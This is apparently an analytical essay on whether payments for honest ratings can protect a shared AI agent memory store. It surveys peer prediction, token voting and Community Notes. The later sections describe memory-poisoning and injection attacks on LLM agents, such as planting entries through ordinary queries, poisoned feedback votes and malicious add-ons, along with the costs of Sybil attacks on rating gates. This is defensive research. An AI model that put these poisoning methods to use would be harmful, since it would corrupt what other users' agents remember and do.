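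The neighbours were good at predicting which businesses would earn the most from a grant. The average business earned an extra 9.5 percent of the grant per month, while businesses that neighbours had ranked in the top third for expected returns earned 24 to 30 percent. People gave these particular rankings before the researchers mentioned any way to influence the grants.

For other questions, the researchers told half the groups that whoever their neighbours ranked highest would get extra tickets in the grant lottery. This made reports 30 to 34 percent less accurate on average. The researchers also randomly chose some groups to receive truth serum payments and some to show their rankings to one another afterwards.

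When the rankings affected the lottery, the payments improved accuracy by more than 100 percent, according to *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. The payments also made people less likely to favour family and close friends, but did little to improve what people reported about themselves. Showing rankings to the group helped when nothing was at stake, but had no clear effect when the lottery was at stake.

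In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, Masetto and Ubfal (2023) reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error that did not change the conclusions.

The results come from conditions that a memory operator would find hard to copy. Participants answered behind a privacy screen, with a surveyor beside them, and could not coordinate. The researchers told them that reporting their true beliefs would earn them an extra 100 rupees (about $1.70) on average, but did not explain the payment formula. Hussam and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour could change as people learn from experience how the payments work.

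The payments were also large relative to what people could gain by lying. Each person had 20 lottery tickets, and the highest-ranked person got one more for each of four questions. In a group of five with one grant, ranking highest on all four would have raised a person's chance of getting the grant from 20 to 23 percent, which is worth about $3. Participants did not know the number of extra tickets and may have imagined a larger benefit, but a truth serum payment of $1.70 was still substantial in comparison. It would not be for a company that expects thousands of dollars in sales from a memory entry recommending its product.

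### The ESP Game and obvious words

The ESP Game used output agreement on a large scale. Players earned only points and had no stake in which labels a picture received, so the best way to score was to type an obvious word, as in the woodcock example.

Players could also have agreed publicly to type the same thing for every picture, such as the letter "a". To prevent this, the designers made some words and single characters taboo and paired players at random for each picture. Words that earlier players had agreed on also became taboo, which pushed later players towards less obvious labels.

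This helped only up to a point, because the taboo words gave clues. If "sky" was taboo, "blue" or "cloud" was a good guess. In 2009, researchers wrote a program that guessed from such associations without using the pictures, and it agreed with its human partner on 69 percent of them. The players' agreement was often real, but it added little that a computer could not have guessed from the existing labels.

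A memory gate with two buttons cannot make "helpful" taboo after the first user presses it, but it could apply the idea to written comments by paying only for problems nobody has reported yet. Otherwise, raters would earn the most by repeating the most obvious complaint.

### Votes weighted by tokens

Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events. In 2025, when bettors disagreed about what had happened, it sent the dispute to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters lock up tokens, and each vote counts in proportion to the number of tokens behind it. Those who vote with the majority earn more tokens, and those who vote against it lose a small part of what they locked up. This is output agreement with the majority, except that some voters count far more than others.

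In March 2025, UMA voters had to decide whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with Donald Trump, a question on which bettors had traded about $7 million. They voted "yes", although the two countries had not signed a deal. According to press reports, one token holder cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket said the result went against its own clarification of the question but refused to give refunds.

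The system does not stop voters from betting on the outcomes they decide. A voter with $1 million in tokens who would lose 0.1 percent of them for being in the minority risks only $1,000, which will not deter someone with a $100,000 bet on the result. A large holder can also influence other voters without persuading them. If one holder has 25 percent of the votes, that side needs only a third of the rest to win, so a voter who wants to be in the majority has a good reason to vote the same way.

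Another dispute that summer was over whether the outfit Volodymyr Zelensky wore to a NATO summit was a suit. Many news outlets had called it one, but UMA voters decided the evidence was not clear enough. The main problem was that the question was ambiguous. When people disagree about what a word means, a reward for joining the majority encourages them to predict which meaning will win. "Did this entry help?" is also ambiguous, and an operator could get more consistent answers by asking something narrower, such as whether the stored command ran without an error.

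The clearest lesson for a shared memory is to avoid giving people more votes for having more money, accounts or agents. SAP's voting limit prevents that, provided that the identities are real.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

On the social network X, unpaid volunteers write Community Notes to correct or explain posts, and other unpaid volunteers rate the notes. A contributor's score rises when their ratings match the final verdict on a note and falls when they don't. Contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes. Many contributors have a political stake in which notes appear.

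X tries to prevent the larger political side from deciding everything. Its algorithm explains each rating by a sum:

rating ≈ average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all of these numbers from the ratings. If people on only one side like a note, the last term accounts for most of their support. A note appears publicly only if its helpfulness term is high enough, which usually requires support from people who tend to disagree with each other.

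This could work in a memory shared by the front-end and back-end teams from the earlier example. Suppose 90 percent of front-end users and 15 percent of back-end users find an entry helpful. If nine out of ten raters are from the front-end team, about 83 percent of the ratings will be "helpful". Giving the two viewpoints equal weight reduces the figure to about 53 percent, so the gate could keep the entry for the front-end team without showing it to everyone. The design of cq gives extra weight to confirmations from different organisations for a similar reason.

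Requiring broad agreement makes a note easier to block than to publish. Most proposed notes never appear. In 2025 simulations of the algorithm, a hostile minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. To get a bad note published, attackers would need accounts that the algorithm placed on both sides. They could build these accounts by rating other notes the way each side does.

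A memory gate with the same rule would be better at keeping bad entries out than at protecting good ones. That may be acceptable when an operator can easily replace a lost entry. It would be a problem for warnings, since an attacker could suppress an entry about a harmful command.

Viewpoints also don't help when both teams miss the same fault, such as working code that sends data to a stranger.

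### Scoring language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies peer prediction to the answers of language models. One model's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely the target answer is before and after reading the source. The source scores

ln(probability after reading / probability before reading)

For example, if the source doubles the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, it scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The models take turns as source and target, and the expert never sees the correct answer.

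The main training experiment started with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers first trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores to those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the opinions of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

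Small experts were often better than large ones at telling honest models from deceptive ones. The proposed explanation is that a strong expert can already predict much of the target's answer, while a weak one has to rely on the source. A misleading source therefore harms the weak expert's prediction more and gets a lower score.

The correlation between average score and accuracy varied widely by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.75 in physics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate answers tended to score higher. An operator using such scores should therefore test them separately on each kind of memory entry, such as coding procedures or facts.

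The results also depended on how many models were deceptive. In one test with four copies of the same model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones. When two or three were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

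These experiments are better evidence about whether the scores can detect deception than about whether payments would prevent it. In the detection tests, prompts told most of the deceptive models to lie, and one had learned misleading behaviour in earlier training, so the models were not choosing to lie for a reward. The scores did shape behaviour in the training experiment, but the model learned from answers that the researchers had already collected and scored. It could not try a new strategy, see how other models responded and settle on an empty answer with them, as the trick-or-treat players did.

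The models also gave the expert far more material than a click does. Their answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included their reasoning, whereas an honest click in the running example carries only 0.152 bits of information about another user's click. The method is therefore a better fit for agents that explain their ratings than for people who click. After checking on entries of known quality that low scores identify careless raters, an operator could use the method to look for agents whose explanations give the expert no information about what other agents found.

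## Raters who gain from what the agent remembers

All the payment rules so far assume that raters care only about the payment. But if a memory entry recommends a company's product, that company and its competitors also care whether the gate keeps the entry. This interest in the gate's decision is the rater's outside stake. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018) note in *Buying Private Data without Verification* that earlier research on paying for honest reports left out such interests.

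Suppose the honesty margin is m, keeping the entry is worth G to the rater, and one false rating raises the chance of that by Δ. Lying costs the rater m in expected payment and brings in ΔG, so the rater lies when

ΔG > m

In the running example, payments of $1.54 and $2.62 give a margin of $1, and the simple gate keeps an entry if at least two of three ratings are "helpful". A disappointed user's rating decides the outcome only when the other two raters disagree, which happens with probability 0.32 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.255 = 0.23. The user therefore lies if keeping the entry is worth more than $4.33 to them.

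If the gate instead follows the majority of eleven ratings, a single rating changes the outcome only when the other ten split evenly. A disappointed user estimates a 0.6 percent chance of such a split, so they would gain from lying only if their stake exceeded $160. Collecting more ratings therefore protects well against individual raters with small stakes, but poorly against a person with several accounts.

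### Six accounts for six dollars

An attacker who controls six of the eleven ratings decides the outcome alone. At a margin of $1 each, six false ratings cost the attacker about $6 in lost rewards, whether the entry brings the attacker $50 or $50,000, because the payments depend only on the ratings.

A more exact calculation gives almost the same figure. Suppose the entry is bad and the system pairs each rating with a random one of the other ten. Six honest accounts would earn $11.59 in total. Six accounts that all rate it "helpful" would earn $5.32, partly by matching each other, so the attack costs $6.27. With five accounts, the attacker would still succeed 62 percent of the time, since one mistaken "helpful" from the six honest raters would be enough.

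The attacker gives up $6.27 in income, but the operator still pays the attacker $5.32 for the false ratings, which would earn nothing if ratings were unpaid. If the bad entry looks good to most users, the payments subsidize the attack outright. When honest raters find the entry helpful 90 percent of the time, a "helpful" rating earns $1.39 on average and an "unhelpful" one earns 26 cents.

### What larger payments would cost

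To deter an attacker who stands to gain $6,000, the operator would need a margin of about $1,000 per rating. Honest raters would then earn an average of $1,410 per rating, so eleven ratings would cost $15,500. The operator does not know which entry the attacker will choose, so it would have to pay this for every entry. For a store the size of SAP's, with 1,144 entries, the total would be nearly $18 million.

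In general, the operator pays about 2.6 times the attacker's potential gain for each entry. Doubling the number of ratings would not reduce this cost, because although the attacker would need about twice as many accounts and the margin could be half as large, the operator would have twice as many raters to pay.

Deterring the same attack costs less if raters can be fined. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which includes fines, the operator would have to put about $1,680 at stake on each rating to make the attack unprofitable. Honest raters would earn $303 each on average, for a total of about $3,300 per entry. But any honest user could lose $1,680 on a single rating, and few would risk that.

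An operator who knew a rater's stake could cancel it by charging the rater what the gate's decision is worth to them. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for experts with an interest in the decision they advise on. This approach may suit a known consultant, but an attacker would hide both the stake and the link between the accounts.

### When small payments are enough

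The cost is much lower when each rating has only a small effect on what raters gain. Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2020), in *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives*, study customers who get a refund in proportion to the share of customers reporting poor service. Without other payments, every customer does best to complain. Goel and colleagues add a version of the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on a rare answer. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the payment scale is larger than

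R / (nδ)

where R is the refund if everyone complains, n is the number of raters, and δ measures how much a rater's own experience changes their forecast of a peer's.

A shared memory could create similar incentives if a team earned credit for the share of "helpful" ratings its entry received. Suppose 20 team members rate the entry, and each would gain $100 if all the ratings were "helpful" and proportionally less otherwise. A member who found the entry unhelpful would then gain $5 by rating it "helpful". In the running example, δ is 0.61/0.25 − 0.39/0.75 = 1.92, so the payment scale has to exceed $5/1.92, or about $2.60. At that scale, honest raters would average $1.25 each, or $25 in total. With 200 raters the total would still be $25, because each rating would change the share by a tenth as much and each payment could be a tenth as large.

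This result depends on the gain rising steadily with each rating. Goel and colleagues say thresholds, such as a refund only if 70 percent complain, lead to different results, which they leave for later work. A gate that keeps or deletes an entry also has a threshold.

It is also still an equilibrium for everyone to lie, and each team member would then earn the full $100. Goel and colleagues prove that a small share of honest raters can remove this equilibrium, as long as the other raters believe the honest ones exist and the payments are large enough. If 10 percent of raters are honest and the rest call every entry helpful, the payment scale in this example has to be about 30 percent higher.

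### Limiting the effect of a false rating

A rater gains by lying when ΔG is greater than m. An operator can raise m by increasing payments, which gives raters more reason to report honestly. The operator can also reduce Δ, the effect of a false rating, which limits the damage even from raters who ignore the payments.

Ghosh and colleagues use both methods in surveys about sensitive matters, such as whether someone has AIDS. Respondents worry about what the published result will reveal about them. The survey adds random noise to the result and bases payments on noisy totals, so no single answer changes the result or the payments much. A small payment can then outweigh the remaining worry. Under some further assumptions about these worries, the total cost of the survey approaches zero as the number of respondents grows. This approach is much less suited to a memory entry with eleven ratings,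 because enough noise to hide one rating would also cause errors at the gate.

Another approach gives raters little influence until they have a record of useful ratings, so it loses some information from genuine raters. In work summarised by IGERT, a US research training programme, Resnick and Sami proved that a recommender system that can withstand n fake accounts must, in the worst case, discard about log₂ n bits of information from every genuine rater. For 1,000 fake accounts, that is about 10 bits. An honest click in the running example carries 0.31 bits of information about whether the entry is sound, so the system might have to ignore roughly the first 30 ratings from each new user, and many users will never rate that many entries.

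*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, even when honest users have incompatible tastes. That could suit a memory store shared by teams with different conventions. But the limit applies to each account, so someone with more accounts can do more damage, and an attacker may need to get only one entry admitted.

### Strategic and hostile raters in one crowd

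Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, combine payments with protection against false reports. Some of their raters are strategic, and the rest are adversarial and may pool their observations and report anything. The goal is to keep the strategic raters honest whatever the adversarial ones do.

Each rater's payment is an estimate of the mutual information between their reports and other raters' reports. Schoenebeck and colleagues measure this by comparing how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the two raters' answers were unrelated. In the running example, two honest raters both say "helpful" 65.25 percent of the time, compared with 56.25 percent if their answers were unrelated. Each of the four possible pairs differs by 9 percentage points. Half the sum of these differences is 0.18, the same amount honest raters earn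 per dollar at stake under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

If the system estimates this from one randomly chosen peer, hostile peers distort the payment. Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the incentives is at most about four times the share of peers who are hostile. In the running example, their guarantee therefore fails once 4.5 percent of raters are hostile, or 1.3 percent if 95 percent of entries are sound.

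Their improved method compares Ann with every other rater, using a separate batch of entries for each. A hostile rater can corrupt only their own batch, which makes the corruption easier to find. Suppose each batch has 100 entries. Honest pairs agree on about 80 percent of them, give or take 4 points, so a batch with 20 percent agreement stands out. A hostile rater could escape notice by lowering agreement to 72 percent, but even if one rater in ten did this, average agreement would fall by less than a point. Agreement varies less in larger batches, so a hostile rater would have to keep it closer to 80 percent to escape notice.

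With enough raters and entries, strategic raters get three guarantees:

- When the other strategic raters are honest, a rater gains almost nothing by lying.
- No other equilibrium pays noticeably more than honesty.
- Honesty pays strictly more than rating without looking at the entries.

Any gain from lying or from another equilibrium shrinks towards zero as the numbers of raters and entries grow. For the batch-based method, the guarantee about other equilibria covers only those in which all strategic raters use the same strategy. It also requires the experiences of every pair of raters to be related in the same way.

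### From 1 in 900 to 40 percent

Qiao and Valiant's theorem, which is used to analyse the batches, allows at most 1/900 of them to be corrupt. A store would therefore need more than 900 raters for the guarantee to cover even one hostile rater. The model also assumes that every rater rates every entry. With 901 raters and SAP's 1,144 entries, each batch would contain only one entry. Schoenebeck and colleagues suggest paying only a random sample of raters when there are too few entries.

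The low limit comes from the method used to analyse the batches, which the operator can replace. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) proves that a faster method works with up to 40 percent of batches corrupt. In simulations with up to 49 percent corrupt, it was nearly as accurate as a method given the identities of the corrupt batches. The proof is less reassuring for stores of realistic size, because guaranteeing a total error of at most 0.05 when 10 percent of batches are corrupt would take about 92,000 entries per batch.

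Schoenebeck and colleagues' other mechanism uses the Dawid–Skene model. Like the running example, the model assumes that each entry has a hidden label, such as sound or bad, and that users' experiences are independent once the label is fixed. The system estimates how common each label is and how often users report success with each kind of entry. It then infers the most likely label for each entry and pays raters for how much their reports reveal about these labels. It divides raters into three groups so that nobody's reports affect the labels used to pay them.

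Here the hostile share must be below both 1/2,700 and a second limit that depends on how different sound and bad entries look to users. By their formula, the second limit is 15 percent in the running example and 1.7 percent if sound entries fail 5 percent of users and bad ones fail 30 percent, as in the truth serum example. Jain and Orlitsky's method would raise the first limit to about 13 percent, so the overall limit would be about 13 percent in the running example and 1.7 percent with the truth serum example's failure rates.

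These models class every rater as either strategic or adversarial, but a rater with an outside stake can be either. A user who would gain $10 from a false rating is adversarial if lying costs $1 and strategic if it costs $20. The operator therefore cannot treat the share of adversarial raters as fixed, since it depends on the payments and on how valuable a place in the agent's memory is.

### How correlated agreement tolerates almost half

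Correlated agreement seems far more robust. Its limit of just under one half, mentioned earlier, is the best case of a more general condition in *Incentives for Federated Learning*. With two possible answers, the rule still rewards honesty if the hostile share γ satisfies

(1 − γ) / γ > (1 − a* − b*) / (1 − a − b)

Here a and b are honest raters' error rates on the two kinds of entry, and a* and b* are the error rates of the best possible judge. The right side equals 1, giving the limit of one half, only if honest raters are as accurate as that judge.

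Memory users will rarely be that accurate. In the running example, they misjudge 10 percent of sound entries and 15 percent of bad ones. An attacker who planted the bad entries knows which they are and can always report the opposite of the truth. The right side is then 1/0.75, and the limit falls to 43 percent. For the subtler bad entries, which 70 percent of users find helpful, the right side is 4 and the limit is 20 percent.

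These limits are much higher than 1/900 partly because the guarantee is weaker. Correlated agreement guarantees only that honesty will pay more than lying, even if the difference is small. In the running example, if 30 percent of raters know the truth and report the opposite, honest raters' earnings fall from 18 cents per dollar at stake to about 5. Schoenebeck and colleagues' payments would stay close to what honest raters would earn without an attack. The proof for correlated agreement also assumes that raters' errors are independent once an entry's quality is fixed, and that the share of hostile raters is the same for the entries being compared.

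### One targeted entry

An attacker who wants one entry kept has no reason to lie about the others. Hostile accounts can rate 1,143 entries honestly, collect the payments and lie only about the remaining entry, the one they want kept. Their ratings will look almost entirely honest, so a guarantee about average payments provides little assurance about that entry.

Suppose a large group rates a bad entry under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and a share h of them always says "helpful". Honest users still call it helpful 15 percent of the time. The entry gets a majority of "helpful" ratings when

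h + 0.15(1 − h) > 0.5

which means h only has to exceed 41 percent. A disappointed user, however, still expects to earn more by being honest until h reaches 59 percent. Between 41 and 59 percent, the payments do exactly what they promise, all the other users report honestly, and the gate still keeps the bad entry.

Guarantees about the average quality of selected items have a similar gap. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows how to select good items even when most raters are hostile. The operator assigns items to raters at random and judges a few items itself. An algorithm finds large groups of raters who rank items similarly, and the operator uses its judgements to decide which group to trust. Without those judgements, hostile raters could copy the honest raters' pattern of ratings but apply it to different items, and nobody could tell which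 group was honest.

Their method finds a set of items whose average quality almost matches that of the best possible set. If the operator selects 800 entries and allows a shortfall of 1 percent, eight of them could be harmful. Ruling out even one would require a shortfall below 1/800. The number of ratings that the theorem requires from each rater grows with the fourth power of the inverse of the shortfall, so going from 10 percent to 1/800 would multiply that number by about 41 million. The operator's own work would grow at least 6,400-fold, and checking every entry would be easier.

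Schoenebeck and colleagues' Dawid–Skene mechanism offers some protection for individual entries. Their main guarantee concerns payments, but one step in the proof shows that the mechanism probably infers every label correctly if it has enough raters and the hostile share is below the limit. It might swap the two labels throughout, but an operator who knows that most entries are sound can correct that.

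The proven limits are also conservative. If the system has the right error rates and a large group rates each entry, attackers in the running example need 46 percent of the ratings to keep a bad entry and 40 percent to remove a sound one. For the subtler entries, they need 51 percent to keep a bad one but only 10 percent to remove a sound one.

### Who gets to rate the entry

These percentages apply to the people who rate the targeted entry, who may differ greatly from the store's users as a whole. The Dawid–Skene mechanism avoids this problem by having everyone rate everything, but in a real store, each entry gets a few ratings from people whose tasks happened to retrieve it.

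Suppose 10 of a store's 1,000 users are hostile and the gate decides by majority vote of eleven ratings. If users choose what to rate, six of the hostile users are enough to decide whether any entry is kept. If the operator instead picks eleven users at random, the chance of keeping a bad entry is about 0.35 percent, compared with 0.27 percent if all the raters were honest. Random selection protects the store more here than any of the payments, at almost no cost.

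But the operator can select raters only from users who have tried the entry, and an attacker's accounts can submit tasks designed to retrieve it. If only 20 genuine users have run the task an entry concerns, the ten hostile accounts make up a third of the possible raters. Even with random selection, the gate would keep a bad entry about 30 percent of the time. Rare tasks are therefore the easiest to attack, and the operator could require more evidence for entries that few established users have tried.

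### Authors who control what raters see

The person who writes an entry can also influence what its raters experience. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in networks where strangers provide services such as internet bandwidth. One participant, the source, has information that the operator wants, and the source can manipulate what the observers see. For example, a computer can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it cannot make itself seem closer.

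Milionis and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honesty strictly best only if no two different truths can produce the same pattern of observations. The computer's location meets this condition if observers surround it, because moving away from one observer means moving towards another. A memory entry does not meet it if its author can make a harmful version behave the same as a sound one for every rater.

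They also show that payments generally cannot prevent collusion in these settings, including cases where the source secretly runs some of the observers. The operator has to address collusion in other ways, such as restricting who can join. An author who rates their own entry from other accounts creates the same problem.

Using different kinds of observers can help deter manipulation. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) considers landowners who are paid for the carbon in their soil and might wet the soil to raise the readings. It proves that payments based on the reports can deter this only if the sensors differ in how they respond to the manipulation. With simulated moisture added to 37,280 real soil measurements, methods that ignored manipulation credited up to 57 percent too much carbon. A method that estimated carbon and manipulation together was about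 seven times less sensitive to the moisture, but less accurate when nobody cheated. This suggests collecting ratings for a shared memory from agents that use different models and tools, since an author would find it harder to make a harmful entry look sound to all of them.

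## Memory poisoning, and which attacks a rating can catch

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four channels through which agents write to memory and six classes of attack that use them to plant harmful entries. They found that agents are easier to attack when they save and retrieve memories more readily. Existing defences against prompt injection, which look for commands hidden in the text an agent reads, do not cover these attacks.

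User ratings might catch some of these attacks, because users see what happens when an agent acts on an entry. Honest users can report a planted entry if it visibly fails. But an attacker can also submit false ratings, and some harmful entries satisfy nearly everyone who uses them. A payment rule that gets those satisfied users to rate honestly helps keep such an entry in memory.

### Poisoning through the ratings

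AI companies often retrain their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what one hostile user could teach a model this way. The user words a prompt so that the model sometimes produces a false statement, and upvotes the answer when it does. The researchers simulated this by retraining Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 10 percent of them from the attacker.

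In one test, the false statement described an invented animal called a "wag". The model chose this statement in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions before retraining and 51 percent afterwards, or 65 percent if the attacker's prompts also included the question "What is a wag?" The researchers also tested a privileged attacker who could put false answers directly into the training data. That attacker succeeded on 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and 93 percent of open-ended ones.

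Ordinary users had much less effect on open-ended answers about facts. In most set-ups the model went back to its original answer. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 rated answers, the model repeated the false claim only 16 percent of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach. With 200 poisoned votes, 60 percent of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks contained the attacker's intended flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing behavior than to overwrite a fact it has learned.

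In a test with false financial news, the attacker's success depended much more on the number of poisoned votes than on their share. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned answers with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without poisoning. The ordinary ratings concerned other subjects, so they did little to cancel the attack.

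This experiment changed a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, rather than a memory store, where an operator can find and delete a bad entry. But honest ratings dilute an attack just as poorly in a store. If six accounts lie about one entry, thousands of honest ratings of other entries don't outvote them.

Payment rules could not have scored these votes, because they compare two people's ratings of the same thing, and here the attacker wrote the prompt and nobody else saw the answer. A memory gate has the same problem if it stores an entry based on a "helpful" rating from the user whose session produced it. The operator could avoid this by counting only ratings from other users who later retrieved the entry.

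Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, poisoned the feedback to an actual memory store and found a much smaller effect. Their store holds lessons for a guard, a program that decides which requests a language model should refuse. Each lesson describes a type of attack and the harmless requests that resemble it. The researchers let an attacker control 10 or 20 percent of the feedback the system used to write new lessons.

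At 20 percent, the share of harmful requests that got past the guard rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 percent. When the attacker instead tried to make the guard refuse harmless requests, wrong refusals rose from 10.8 to 15.4 percent. The system retrieved poisoned lessons for only 2 to 8 percent of requests, and a second check removed at least a third of those. An attacker who could write directly to the store did more harm, raising wrong refusals to 32.1 percent.

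These results are encouraging, but they are averages over many requests, and an attacker may care about only one subject. The guard also treats a retrieved lesson as advice it can ignore. Agents that closely copy retrieved entries, like those in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, would probably be easier to mislead.

An attacker may not need a false entry. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models genuine records and varied only which records the memory kept. They counted only cases where the agent behaved properly both without memory and with a fair selection of records. A biased selection caused the unwanted behaviour in 52 to 91 percent of these cases, depending on the model and the form of the question. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash learned from all the records, its rate of proper behaviour rose from 29 to 96 percent.

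Pan and colleagues chose the records directly, so their experiment does not show how many false votes such an attack would take. But a memory gate also chooses which records to keep, so false "unhelpful" ratings on sound entries can poison a memory. Under some rules, this takes very few accounts. In the earlier example, two fake accounts were enough to remove a sound entry under the surprisingly popular rule.

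### Entries planted through ordinary use

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a regular user can plant entries in a shared memory just by asking questions. In the attack, called MINJA, the attacker might ask about one patient and add text that leads the agent to look up a different one. The agent saves its own faulty reasoning as an example. When someone else asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the example and repeats the mistake.

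Dong and colleagues tested this on agents for health records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the planted reasoning for 98.2 percent of the attacker's queries and later repeated it for 76.8 percent of the victims' queries. The rate for victims' queries ranged from 57 percent for health records to 99 percent for shopping with GPT-4o.

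Dong and colleagues describe an agent that uses feedback from the person who asked the question to decide whether to store the record. That person is the attacker, so the feedback offers no protection. In the experiments, only the shopping agent stored records selectively. The other two agents stored everything because their users could not judge whether the result was right.

The same difficulty limits what later ratings can catch. A shopper who receives the wrong item will notice, but a nurse who sees a plausible prescription that belongs to another patient may not. Users who ask about anything else will rarely have a reason to complain. On three of the four datasets, the attack lowered performance on other questions by less than 2 points on average, though the drop was 10 points on general-knowledge questions.

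Payments can also discourage the few victims who notice an attack from reporting it, as when one user spots code that sends data to a stranger. Under the payments of $1.54 and $2.62, a victim who expects fewer than 37 percent of the others to notice earns more by keeping quiet.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026) tried the attack under more realistic conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They used a health-record agent, one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. The memory was empty at first, and they then added six correct entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

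| Correct entries at the start | Attack queries | Entries retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini (%) | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 53 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38 | 27 |

Six correct entries almost stopped the attack. The two entries about the patient under attack often matched the victim's question better than the poisoned entries did, and gave the agent a correct example to copy. Doubling the number of attack queries made no difference, but retrieving more entries brought the poisoned ones back into the prompt. With Llama, the attacker still planted the false reasoning almost every time, but the agent didn't act on it until it retrieved more entries.

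Sunil and colleagues expect attacks to be even harder in hospitals with millions of records. That seems likely for common questions, but even a large memory may contain few correct entries about a rare one. The agent they tested also compared questions letter by letter, while most memory systems compare meanings. Dong and colleagues had found a less consistent effect when they increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100. Attack success fell from 69 to 31 percent on one set of patient records, but stayed above 80 percent on the other and in the shopping test.

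Correct entries on a subject therefore help protect a memory gate's users from bad ones. An attacker who first voted out the correct entries about a patient would recreate the conditions in the table's top row, so the gate should require more evidence before it deletes one of the last entries on a subject.

Attackers can also reach agents that serve only one person. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) designed one such attack in *MEMORY Wins All*. The attacker posts biased comments on social media and publishes an add-on that summarises popular posts. If a user installs the add-on, it saves the attacker's comments to the agent's memory. In two of four kinds of task, the agent later took the attacker's side at least 96 percent of the time with six smaller models, and 91 percent with GPT-5.5. The add-on passed all eight security scanners the researchers tried. The researchers' own defence caught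 82 percent of the planted entries and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of harmless ones.

Ratings would be a weak defence here. The user sees an answer that leans towards one opinion and can't easily tell that a stranger planted it. Nobody else uses that memory, so the user's ratings can't be compared with anyone else's.

A better question can sometimes solve the problem. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that read other agents' posts on a social platform. The attacker's post quotes a conversation in which someone says they prefer a certain tool, and the agent reading it stores this as its own user's preference. Across five memory systems and six models, the agents later chose the attacker's tool 92 percent of the time. In a second version of the attack, they also passed the tool private information 70 percent of the time.

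A user who asked for a weather forecast and got one would honestly rate the answer "helpful". But the same user could immediately reject the memory entry if the system displayed it with the question "Is this your preference?" The operator wouldn't have to pay for an honest answer, because the user wants their agent to work properly.

### Harmful entries that honest users approve

Some memory entries do no harm until a particular situation arises. In the attack studied in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), an assistant reads a manipulated document or web page and stores an invented fact about its user. The fact has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant, so anyone who rates the assistant before then has no harm to report.

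Suppose an entry works as well as a sound one in 99 percent of tasks and does harm in the rest. If three people rate it, the chance that at least one of them has met the trigger is 3 percent. With eleven ratings it is 10 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the number of ratings n has to satisfy

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which takes 299 ratings. If the trigger occurs in one task in a thousand, it takes about 3,000. A store the size of SAP's, with 1,144 entries, would need about 342,000 ratings to test every entry for triggers that occur in 1 percent of tasks. If only one user in ten rates, an average of ten people will have met the trigger by the time one of them rates the entry.

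A single "unhelpful" rating would not expose the entry either. Sound entries in the running example disappoint 10 percent of users, and this one would disappoint 10.9 percent. The gate would need about 12,500 honest ratings to distinguish this entry from a sound one by their totals, with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction.

A separate button for reporting harm would make a warning stand out, because few users of sound entries would press it. But the same payments would discourage reports from the victims who understand the attack best. A victim who realises that the entry failed only because of a rare trigger, and that nearly everyone else will find it helpful, would not be rewarded for reporting the failure. A victim who simply thinks the entry is bad would still expect to earn more by reporting it.

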